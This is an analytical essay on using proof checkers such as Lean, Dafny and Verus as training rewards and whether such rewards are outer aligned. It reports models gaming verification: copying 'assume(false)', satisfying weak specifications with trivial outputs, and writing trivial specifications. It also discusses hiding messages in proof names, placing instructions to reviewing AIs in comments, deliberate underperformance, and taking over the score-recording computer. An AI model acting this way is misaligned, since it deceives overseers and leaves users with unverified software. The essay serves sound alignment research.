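The Lean theorems state the official Navier-Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts a proof of any of four statements, labelled A to D. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean files for the result, the theorems are C and D, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. A breakdown under such a force doesn't show that a fluid can break down on its own. People who mainly wanted to know whether it can had to wait until November, when Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity,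 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved it can, also with a Lean version.

**Does it match the written proof?** Not everywhere, and this is what Bastounis and colleagues object to.

A small example shows how a passing Lean proof can accompany a wrong written one. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof.

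This is expected if the only test is whether Lean accepts the proof. The model keeps revising until something passes, and a faithful translation of a flawed argument never will. The test therefore pushes the model away from the text exactly where the text has a mistake.

### How serious are the mismatches?

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's paper and Lean code differ. The first is an estimate for the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses m + 5, so its estimate is weaker than the paper's.

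The written version can be checked by hand:

1. Split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
2. Solving for φ multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m.
4. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all k is finite, so the bound holds.

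With m + 5 derivatives, the exponent is −4 and the sum is again finite, so both estimates are correct. They differ by one derivative, which doesn't matter here because F has derivatives of every order.

The second mismatch is more substantial. In a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre. The Lean bound includes a quantity missing from the paper's, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The methods also differ. The paper cites a general theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses only a simpler special case of it, probably because that was easier to prove from scratch.

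Neither example reveals a mistake in OpenAI's paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether its argument is correct. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that the paper needs ordinary refereeing even though its main theorem is certain. Refereeing matters to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result, because Lean may have checked only a weaker version of it.

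### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much bigger claim that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

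The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. No program can decide this for every equation, even with an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given equation has a solution. The program could use the device to test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if every equation had a solution, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse the text when r does not exist, so no program can be faithful in every case. More complicated definitions lead to even harder questions, without limit.

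The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on translation in practice. It shows that no single method works for every text in an infinite family, which doesn't make any particular paper hard to translate. The same limit applies to people, since no mathematician has a method for deciding all these cases either. The informal claim that the problem is harder than every computational problem is also too strong, because the problem would then have to be harder than itself.

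A translator can also avoid proving that n exists by making its existence a hypothesis of the theorem, as in "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This takes no difficult computation, and a reader can see that the existence of n remains to be shown. The argument works only if translation includes checking everything the author assumed.

The example does reveal a practical danger. A model might define n like this, where `B_e n` means that the equation for n has no solution:

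```
noncomputable def n_e : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | B_e n}
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no suitable n exists. Lean sets n to 0 and r to 1 and accepts the theorem without reporting that n is missing. It has proved that (1 + 1)² = 1² + 2 + 1.

A project at Meta gives better evidence that faithful translation is hard for current systems. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The team had mainly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community who examined one of the books. The team claimed in its paper to have formalized 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find one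 without a fatal error. Another reader, Brian Nugent, found that the theorems proved in the algebraic geometry part were exactly those already in Mathlib.

### A proof that nobody can explain

Even a proof that passes all four of Buzzard's tests may not give mathematicians everything they wanted. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, according to Maier. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

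Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, a frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, came first because people can read it. The proof that a fluid can break down without an outside force came second. Its general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs to be written properly. The Riemann proof came last, although Tao noted that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help.

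A proof can be reliable even if people can't follow it, as Alpöge's was. On the day Alpöge released it, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which people could read but not rely on. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres recounts.

How much it matters that people understand a proof depends on why they wanted the result. Thousands of published theorems are conditional on the Riemann hypothesis. A certified proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them, even if nobody understood the proof. A reward for proving the right statement fully captures this large benefit.

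For other problems, the answer was never the main thing people wanted. Tao (2026) made this point about Navier–Stokes on Mastodon a few days before OpenAI's announcement. A proof would not change weather forecasting much, because engineers already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly because it might lead to further advances, and Tao worried that a solution produced mostly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

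A comment under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) gives an example of what such a solution might lack. Another reader had asked whether Grigori Perelman advanced science or just solved a problem when he proved the Poincaré conjecture. The commenter replied that Perelman had introduced new ways of controlling Ricci flow, a process that gradually smooths out a curved space, and other mathematicians have since used them. The blog post itself describes a new role for Lean as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they write an explanation.

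A declaration started by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In outer alignment terms, this is an objection to the reward itself. Even if every link in the four-link chain held, a model could earn full reward for proving millions of theorems that taught nobody anything.

Many people who use a theorem need only to know that it is true, so the medallists' view is not the only reasonable one. But Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's ordinary duty. At a minimum, the author should say which steps are new and which are well known. She criticizes OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 documents without properly crediting the ideas in them. Lean checks none of this. A reward could favour shorter proofs, as AlphaProof's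 does, but a short proof may still be hard for people to follow.

People have begun to supply the missing explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate about primes followed by two well-understood steps. With the help of several AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory but does not yet prove any of them outright.

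## Does the reward work as well for proofs about software?

A proof checker can also check claims about programs. Developers give a model a *specification*, a formal description of what a program must do, and the model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every input. In Lean, the claim is an ordinary theorem and the kernel checks its proof. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the model instead adds hints to the program, and an automated solver tries to complete the proof. One such hint is a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The simplest reward is pass or fail, as in mathematics.

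The last link of the four-link chain is weaker for software. Mathematicians settled the statement of a famous theorem long ago, and many people have checked it. A program's specification is usually new, so few people have read it, and sometimes the model wrote it. It also often covers only part of what the users want. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes the two ways a specification can go wrong. It can allow too much, so that a wrong program passes, or demand too much, so that a correct program fails.

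### An empty list is in order

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, a condition the output must meet. It requires that no entry of b be larger than any entry after it. The program between the braces returns the empty list, which has no two entries to compare, so it meets the postcondition and passes.

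Requiring b to be as long as a would not be enough, because the program could return a list of zeros. The missing condition is that b must be a rearrangement of a:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which values occur and how often, but not their order. If the input is [3, 1, 3], the output must contain one 1 and two 3s, and the only sorted list that does is [1, 3, 3]. The two conditions determine the output for every input, so a program that gives wrong answers can't pass, though a very slow one can.

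### A program that never finishes

In the discussion of a better checker that Rute started, Niels Voss imagined a homework assignment to write a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. A student could cheat like this:

```
abbrev NextPrime :=
  {f : Nat → Nat // ∀ n, n < f n ∧ (f n).Prime}

partial def cheat (u : Unit) : NextPrime := cheat u
```

1. A member of the type `NextPrime` is a function together with a proof that it always returns a larger prime.
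2. The student proves that the type has a member, which follows from the infinitude of primes. (The code above leaves this proof out.) The proof need not say how to compute anything.
3. The keyword `partial` lets a function call itself without a proof that it ever stops. Lean asks only for evidence that the type has a member, which the student has just supplied.
4. `cheat` has the required type, but it calls itself forever and never returns a prime.

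This causes no contradiction, because the kernel doesn't use the code inside `cheat` and treats it as an unspecified member of the type. GasStationManager, whose website sets programming challenges with proofs, therefore bans `partial` in submitted files. Even without such tricks, anyone who runs a program also has to trust Lean's compiler.

### What models learned from weak specifications

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of programming problems. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so this is not a pass rate. Tan then read the model's logged answers to five of the problems. The specification for one, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. The specification for another, about the remaining area of a farm,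 included a helper function that calculated the area, and the model called it.

Returning 0 does not solve the cowbell problem. The farm program gives the right answer, so a customer might be happy with it, but a model that earns rewards this way gets little practice at programming.

Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149, dropping those with unfaithful specifications, serious leaks or trivial solutions. On the remaining tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Weak specifications probably explain part of the difference, but the filter also removed easy problems. A 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times did better, raising its share of verified programs from 5.4% to 31.1%.

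A model can also switch the verification off. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had a model translate Dafny programs into Verus, then showed it the successful translations as examples for the next round, without changing its weights. In a test without the system's usual filters, one translation contained `assume(false)`, which tells Verus to accept a false statement as true. The model copied this and soon used it in every program. After the researchers blocked it, the model wrote trivial specifications and used a debugging feature that permits infinite loops.

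Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a reward to prevent this. The model receives a fixed specification, and an audit checks every submission for changes to it and for unproved assumptions. The reward also gives partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
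| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The list of things to prove is fixed in advance, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones. Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate at writing and verifying held-out DafnyBench programs from 66.1% to 93.5%. An otherwise identical run with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, which lets the model learn even from groups of attempts that all fail.

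The audit guards against the model changing the specification, but it does not test whether the specification was good to begin with, so the empty-list program would still pass.

### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a finished program and writes a specification for it. The simplest reward counts the specification as a pass whenever Dafny can prove that the program meets it. Yan and colleagues compared this with a reward that also required the specification to be at least as strong as a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dafny checks this by proving that the new specification covers every input the reference covers, and that its guarantees about the output imply the reference's.

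| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the simple reward, the smallest model nearly tripled its verification rate, but its specifications were hardly more likely to match the reference. Yan and colleagues found that models left out guarantees that were hard to prove. For a program that searches a grid for a princess, the reference specification guarantees that the returned position contains her, while the one written by the model trained on verification alone guarantees only that each coordinate lies between −1 and the edge of the grid.

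The model trained with the strength reward wrote a specification with two guarantees. If both returned coordinates are −1, there is no princess, and if neither is −1, she is at that position. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it doesn't cover the case where only one coordinate is −1, so a program could return (−1, 0) and still meet the specification.

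A model also earns no extra reward for improving on a reference. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference with a set of wrong outputs, made by running each program on chosen inputs and changing the results. It rewards a verified specification for each wrong output that the specification rules out.

For example, a program might be meant to return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5, and the wrong outputs used to test the specification are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output is 99. A specification that only requires the result for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every entry rules out only the output 3, one of the four wrong outputs, so it scores 1/4. Also requiring the result to be one of the entries rules out 14 and 100 and raises the score to 3/4. To rule out 99, the specification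 must also require −1 for an empty list.

Half of the total reward depends on this score and the other half on producing code that compiles and verifies, so these two specifications earn 0.625 and 0.875. Specifications that are obviously empty, such as `ensures true`, earn 0. On a test set of longer programs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way ruled out 24.3% of the wrong outputs on its first attempt, compared with 18.2% before this training. A version trained with a reward like Yan and colleagues' ruled out 17.6%.

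Both halves of the reward are necessary, because a specification can rule out every wrong output by ruling out the correct ones too. When Huang and colleagues removed the credit for verification, a smaller model's specifications ruled out more wrong outputs, but fewer of the specifications verified than before training.

This method measures how well a specification describes what the program does, not what people wanted it to do. If the program has a bug, the buggy output counts as right and the correct output may be among the outputs labelled wrong. Reinforcement learning would then favour a specification that treats the bug as correct behaviour.

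In the training loop of *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model invents both specifications and programs to meet them. The specifications don't express anyone else's intention, so they can't misstate one. A trivial specification wastes training effort but, like AlphaProof's mistranslated problems, misleads nobody unless someone later relies on the program.

### Is the specification strong enough?

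One easy way to test a specification is to look for a trivial, wrong program that satisfies it. AlphaVerus has a model try to write one for each translated specification, for example by returning an empty array, and discards the specification if the model succeeds. This test would catch the faulty sorting specification. If the model fails, that is only weak evidence that the specification is correct, because a subtler wrong program may still pass.

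Another test uses examples with known answers. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 Lean programming tasks with both right and wrong outputs. In one task, the program must remove the entry at position k from a list. The specification has three conditions: the list gets one entry shorter, the entries before position k stay the same, and those after it move one place toward the start. Counting from 0, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4] each break exactly one condition, so a specification that lacked any one of the conditions would accept one of these outputs.

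Dafny can run a similar test by proof, because code that calls a method may rely only on the method's specification. If the specification requires only that the output be ordered, Dafny can't prove that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], even if the method sorts correctly. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied tests like this to 110 programs and found that they reliably exposed weak postconditions, though a few edge cases needed extra tests. Like unit tests, these tests check only specific examples, so they can miss cases.

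The strictest method is to prove that the model's specification is equivalent to a trusted one. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote specifications by hand for 161 short programming problems and kept them hidden from the model. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. They avoided specifications that, like the one for Tan's farm problem, contain a ready-made solution.

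Even so, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification has "P and Q" where it should have "if P, then Q". For example, no program can satisfy "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest entry" for every input, because the statement is false when the list is empty.

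Impossible specifications also break the equivalence test. The test checks whether exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications, so two specifications that no program satisfies will pass, however different they are. Claude Opus 4.6 proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that satisfies each specification, which would rule these cases out.

Other specifications failed the test because the English description was ambiguous. Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the problems, according to the agents' judgment, which the researchers inspected, but it could prove equivalence to the hidden specification for only 41.6%. Most of this gap came from errors in the hidden specifications, but in 13 problems both versions were reasonable readings of the English. A reward based on equivalence would penalize a model for choosing a reasonable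 reading that differed from the hidden specification.

Trying to write the program is a poor way to find these errors. Claude wrote programs that provably met 34 of the flawed specifications, and each program would have earned a reward in training.

### A verified model and an unfixed bug

A specification can also describe something other than the software people run. Ma and colleagues used SWE-Proof, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, the agent writes a small separate program that models how the project should behave, and proves that program correct with Nagini, a Python verifier. After training, the 35-billion-parameter model did this for every held-out issue.

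Ma and colleagues also asked for a repair to the project itself. In one run, a second model trained only to write proofs helped the agent. Up to 88.1% of the small programs passed verification, but at most 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. Training raised these figures from 76.1% and 59.6%, so practice at the proofs may have helped with the repairs. But Nagini did not check the repairs, and the reward for them came from ordinary tests.

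## Do definitions based on optimal policies count this reward as outer aligned?

Definitions based on optimal policies usually don't count this reward as outer aligned, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Under the plain definition, a reward is outer aligned if doing as well as possible on it is what the designers want, but this leaves open what happens when several policies do equally well. Researchers have written more exact versions, which give odd results for a proof checker.

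### Four definitions

In early 2020 Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, called a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with people's goals. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so training makes it small.) Finnveden (2021), in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, discusses this definition. If V(π) is the average reward of a policy π and V* is the highest possible average, the condition is:

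every policy π with V(π) = V* is aligned.

One good optimal policy is therefore not enough. A single bad one makes the reward fail.

Hubinger revised the definition that November in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020). Under the new definition, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are *intent aligned*. Such a model, according to a footnote, has the best possible loss on every data point it encounters, including after training. An agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour reveals would involve no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic, so an agent that makes honest mistakes can still be intent aligned.

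Real training never quite reaches an optimum, so some researchers also require nearly optimal policies to be good. For a small margin ε, the condition becomes:

every policy π with V(π) ≥ V* − ε is aligned.

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (Hilton, 2022) gives a definition that looks weaker. For reinforcement learning, it requires only that some aligned policy get a higher average reward on the training data than any unaligned policy.

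On the same data, though, Hilton's version is equivalent to being outer aligned at optimum, as long as an optimal policy exists. No aligned policy could outscore an unaligned policy that was optimal, and if all the optimal policies are aligned, each of them outscores every unaligned policy. Hilton's version is weaker only because it ignores behavior outside the training data. "Aligned" also has to mean aligned on that data, because a policy that behaves badly only elsewhere gets the same average score as one that behaves well everywhere. Hilton treats bad behavior outside the training data as a separate problem, robustness.

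A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found its definitions confusing and asked for mathematical notation and at least a very simple toy model. Three statements are enough to build a toy model for a proof checker.

### Three statements

Suppose a prover receives the usual reward of 1 or 0 on each of three statements:

- **Faithful:** Every natural number is at most its square. This is provable and is what people meant.
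- **Misstated:** There is a prime number. This is provable, but people meant that there are infinitely many.
- **False:** No even number is prime. Someone forgot the condition "greater than 2".

With a perfect checker, the best possible total is 2, one point for each provable statement. The prover only has to show that 2 is prime to earn the point on the misstated one.

Suppose the designers would rather have the model report the misstated theorem than prove it. A model that reports it gets a total reward of 1, so it isn't optimal. Every optimal policy proves that 2 is prime, so the reward fails the at-optimum definition and Hilton's. It also fails the near-optimal version, which covers all the optimal policies as well as near-optimal ones.

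Hilton describes outer alignment as a matter of data quality. The misstated theorem fits that description well, because the checker worked correctly but an error in the data gave the wrong behaviour a higher score. He warns that ordinary mistakes like this could do as much harm as errors on tasks too hard for people to judge.

The answer is less clear under the definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, because few people would call a proof that a prime exists bad or dangerous. A useless proof matters more if it certifies software whose specification omits a safety condition.

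A model could also do both, by proving the misstated theorem and adding a comment about the mistake. Lean ignores comments, so this policy gets 2 with or without the comment, and the reward gives the model no reason to include the warning or leave it out.

On the false statement, every output earns 0, including an honest admission of failure, a page of insults and a false claim of success. A policy can therefore write anything there and still be optimal. Even if the designers were happy to have the misstated theorem proved as written, the reward would not count as outer aligned if any of those outputs was harmful.

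How much the tie matters depends on what happens to failed attempts. If the model can only write text, and a program deletes each failed attempt before anyone reads it, nothing the model writes on the false statement can do harm. The same checker could therefore count as outer aligned in that pipeline but not in one that shows failed attempts to users.

Allowing ties to avoid the problem would make Hilton's definition too weak. An aligned policy would then only have to score at least as high as every unaligned one, so a reward that is always 1 would pass, because all policies tie under it.

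### One reachable bug

Now suppose the checker has one bug, and the model could write some text that exploits it to get any statement accepted. The best total rises to 3, but an honest prover still gets 2 because the false statement has no valid proof. Every optimal policy therefore exploits the bug on that statement, so none are honest, whereas some were with the perfect checker. An optimal policy may also exploit the bug on the other two statements, since an exploit earns as much as a real proof.

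The bug seems to be a fault in the reward as well as in the software, because the prover receives whatever number the pipeline returns, bugs included. Hubinger has rejected the distinction between the two kinds of fault, on the grounds that the ways of hacking a loss function are part of its specification.

The definition counts the reward as misaligned no matter how hard the bug is to find. Suppose a developer samples 8,192 proofs at each step, as DeepSeek did, for 1,000 steps, or about 8 million proofs in total. If each proof has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing the exploit, the run has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of ever producing it, and the reward still counts as misaligned.

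This makes the definition a poor guide to real checkers. Lean's kernel had several soundness bugs in 2026, some of them years old. By this definition, fixing the last bug could change a reward from misaligned to aligned without changing how any trained model behaves.

Extending the definition to near-optimal policies doesn't make this reward outer aligned. Suppose only one training statement in a million is false, and the model can prove all the others honestly. An honest prover's average reward is then within a millionth of the best possible, so it counts as near-optimal. But the definition requires every near-optimal policy to be aligned, including the optimal policy that uses the bug.

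A more informative measure is how much reward a model gives up by behaving as the designers want. Suppose 10% of the training statements are misstated but provable, 5% are false, and the model can prove all the faithful ones. With a perfect checker, a model that reports misstatements instead of proving them gives up an average of 0.10 points per statement. If a bug makes the checker accept a proof of any statement, the model gives up 0.15. This measure distinguishes a training set with many mistakes from one with few, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to find the bug.

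### Rewarding disproofs

Developers can break the tie on the false statement by also giving 1 point for a valid disproof. The model can then earn a point honestly by showing that 2 is both even and prime. These are the totals on the three statements:

| Policy | Perfect checker | One bug | Perfect checker, disproofs count | One bug, disproofs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the misstatement instead of proving it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
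| Honestly proves or disproves everything it can | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Proves the two provable statements and tries the bug on the false one | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With a perfect checker, every optimal policy now disproves the false statement. With the buggy checker, the best total is still 3, and an honest prover reaches it. Using the bug no longer earns extra reward, but the reward still fails the definition because policies that use the bug are also optimal.

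Rewarding disproofs doesn't help with the misstated theorem, because the model that reports the mistake still loses a point. It also doesn't help with a statement that Lean can neither prove nor disprove, such as the continuum hypothesis. For such a statement, every output gets the same reward if the checker is perfect, and only an exploit earns the point if it isn't.

Who chooses between proving and disproving also matters. AlphaProof couldn't choose during training. If a prover is told both to prove and to disprove each of the three statements, it has six tasks. With a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, an honest prover can earn at most 3, while a policy that uses the bug could earn 6. Dropping disproved statements, as AlphaProof does, removes some of the impossible tasks. A prover that could choose would never face an impossible task on a statement that Lean can prove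 or disprove.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Disprove* that AI research has focused almost entirely on proving. They made about 575,000 practice problems by removing a condition from a provable theorem, as in the statement about even numbers. Without the condition the theorem may be false, and the model looks for a counterexample. Their trained model succeeded on the first attempt 47% to 74% more often than the strongest existing model.

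Their reward has a loophole that shows how a tie can arise even when Lean makes no mistake. Here is how it works for the theorem that no even number greater than 2 is prime, with "greater than 2" removed:

1. One model proposes a counterexample. The right answer is 2, but suppose it proposes 0.
2. Another model must prove that some number is even and prime. It is supposed to use the proposed number, but it can use 2.
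3. It must also prove that some number breaks the missing condition, which means a number no greater than 2. It can use 0.
4. Lean accepts both proofs, and the wrong proposal gets the full reward.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lean's check doesn't guarantee that a proof uses the proposed number. A simple fix would be to put the number into the statement. Lean would then require a proof that 0 itself is even and prime, which is impossible.

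### What else a valid proof contains

Ties also occur on faithful, provable statements, because a theorem has many valid proofs. This one contains more than it needs:

```
theorem small (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  -- any text at all can go here
  have unused : 3 + 3 = 6 := rfl
  rfl
```

The last line alone would be enough. A model can add any number of unused facts, give them any names, and write anything in the comments without changing a reward of 1 or 0. If a long proof has 40 places where the model can choose between two names, it has 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion, and the choice of version could carry a hidden 40-bit message, or five ordinary characters. More simply, a comment could mislead readers about what the theorem shows, or give instructions to another AI model that reviews the file.

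So the reward can fail the at-optimum definition even with a perfect checker and no mistakes in the statements. Taken literally, the definition would reject any reward that depends only on the proof. For every optimal prover, one can imagine another that writes the same proofs, and so gets the same reward, but also tampers with the computer it runs on. The definition gives a sensible answer only after someone specifies what the model is able to do.

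Developers often care about the form of a proof as well as its validity. *Seed-Prover* (2025) adds a formatting penalty to the usual reward to encourage the model to write lemmas before the main theorem. *Aristotle* (2025) instead cleans up and shortens the proof after the search.

Rewarding short proofs removes many ties. The reward in *NanoProof* (2026) is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, and AlphaProof similarly counts the tactics in the longest branch. A pointless step in that branch lowers the reward by one. But if one branch takes five tactics and the other three, the model can add two pointless tactics to the shorter branch without changing the reward. Comments and names don't affect the reward either.

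### Finnveden's defence

Finnveden argued that many prediction tasks are outer aligned at optimum. Hubinger had doubted this for at least one proposal that relies on prediction, because of the *universal prior*. This is an idealized prediction method that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. Paul Christiano had argued that some of these explanations contain intelligent agents, which could predict accurately for a while to gain trust, then distort their predictions to gain power.

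Finnveden replied that a predictor that did this would not be optimal, because distorting a prediction makes it less accurate. A model that answers every science question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against people, since any change would make an answer wrong. He accepted that a dangerous model could look optimal throughout training and misbehave afterwards, but counted that as an inner alignment problem.

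At first sight, a proof checker suits this argument well. Finnveden points out that it is often hard to say what optimal performance means, for example when a model trained on internet text receives a prompt unlike anything in that text. This difficulty doesn't arise when code can verify success, as in chess, and code can also verify proofs.

However, Finnveden's point about wiggle room depends on each question having one right answer, as "Is 91 prime?" does (no, because it is 7 × 13). A request for a proof has many. Finnveden recognizes this case and says that when several answers are optimal, one has to check every combination of them. For a prover, that means every combination of valid proofs, including their comments and unused steps.

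Developers could take away most of this freedom by having a program check the proof, delete it, and report only that the theorem is proved. This would suit someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but nobody could learn anything from the proof.

Finnveden makes an exception for predictions that affect the world. A model could achieve a very low loss by making predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. A proof can't change whether its theorem is true, but a prover's results can change which theorems it receives next. *NanoProof* offers a theorem less often once the prover has proved it several times in a row. A prover that maximized its reward over the whole training run might therefore fail an easy theorem now and then to keep receiving it.

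Even when a program checks the proofs, whether a policy that fails on purpose counts as optimal depends on where the task ends. For reinforcement learning, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* bases its definition on the optimal policy in the environment the model actually experiences. If that environment is a single theorem, failing on purpose only loses reward. If it is the whole training run, failing on purpose could increase the total reward.

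### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) applies outer alignment to *STEM AI*, a proposal close to a trained prover. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine its internal workings, to make sure it isn't modeling anything else. A model with little information about people should be worse at tricking them.

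AlphaProof comes fairly close to this. According to Hubert and colleagues, its network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Provers built on general-purpose language models don't come close, because those models were trained on a great deal of text about people.

Hubinger concluded that STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. He expected the best possible STEM AIs to have *convergent instrumental goals*, such as getting more resources, which help achieve almost any other goal. Pursuing them could bring the AIs into conflict with people.

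A system that tries to prove as many theorems as it can could always use more computers, because any search with a limited budget misses some theorems. The worry is reasonable for such a system, but it doesn't apply in the same way to an optimal policy, which is a rule that gives each statement an output with the highest possible reward. An optimal policy already has a proof for every provable statement, so more computers would not raise its score.

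Both readings appear in Hubinger's overview. He introduces outer alignment by asking whether people would like a model that was trying to optimize the reward. Elsewhere he treats it as a question about how a model behaves at the lowest possible loss. A model that is trying to optimize the reward may seek more resources because it is not yet optimal. At the optimum, resources matter only if they can raise the reward further, for example by letting the model take over the computer that records its score.

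This explains part of the disagreement between Finnveden and Hubinger. Finnveden thought STEM AI would be outer aligned at optimum, and he presented the universal prior as Hubinger's reason for doubting it. But in the overview, Hubinger doubts STEM AI because of instrumental goals. He raises the universal prior when discussing *microscope AI*, a proposal to learn from a predictive model's internal knowledge without letting it act. Finnveden's view is better for a system that can only give answers and has one right answer to each question. Hubinger's worry is stronger for an agent that can run programs and acquire computing power while it looks for a proof.

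Hubinger still thought STEM AI might be aligned overall if the transparency tools prevented the dangerous behaviour in practice. He also warned that a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects could build another model that reasons about other subjects.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid the optimum altogether. They compare the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward, which measures what people want. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average true reward and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

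J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from π′ to π then improves the training score but worsens the real result. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward is safe from any starting policy.

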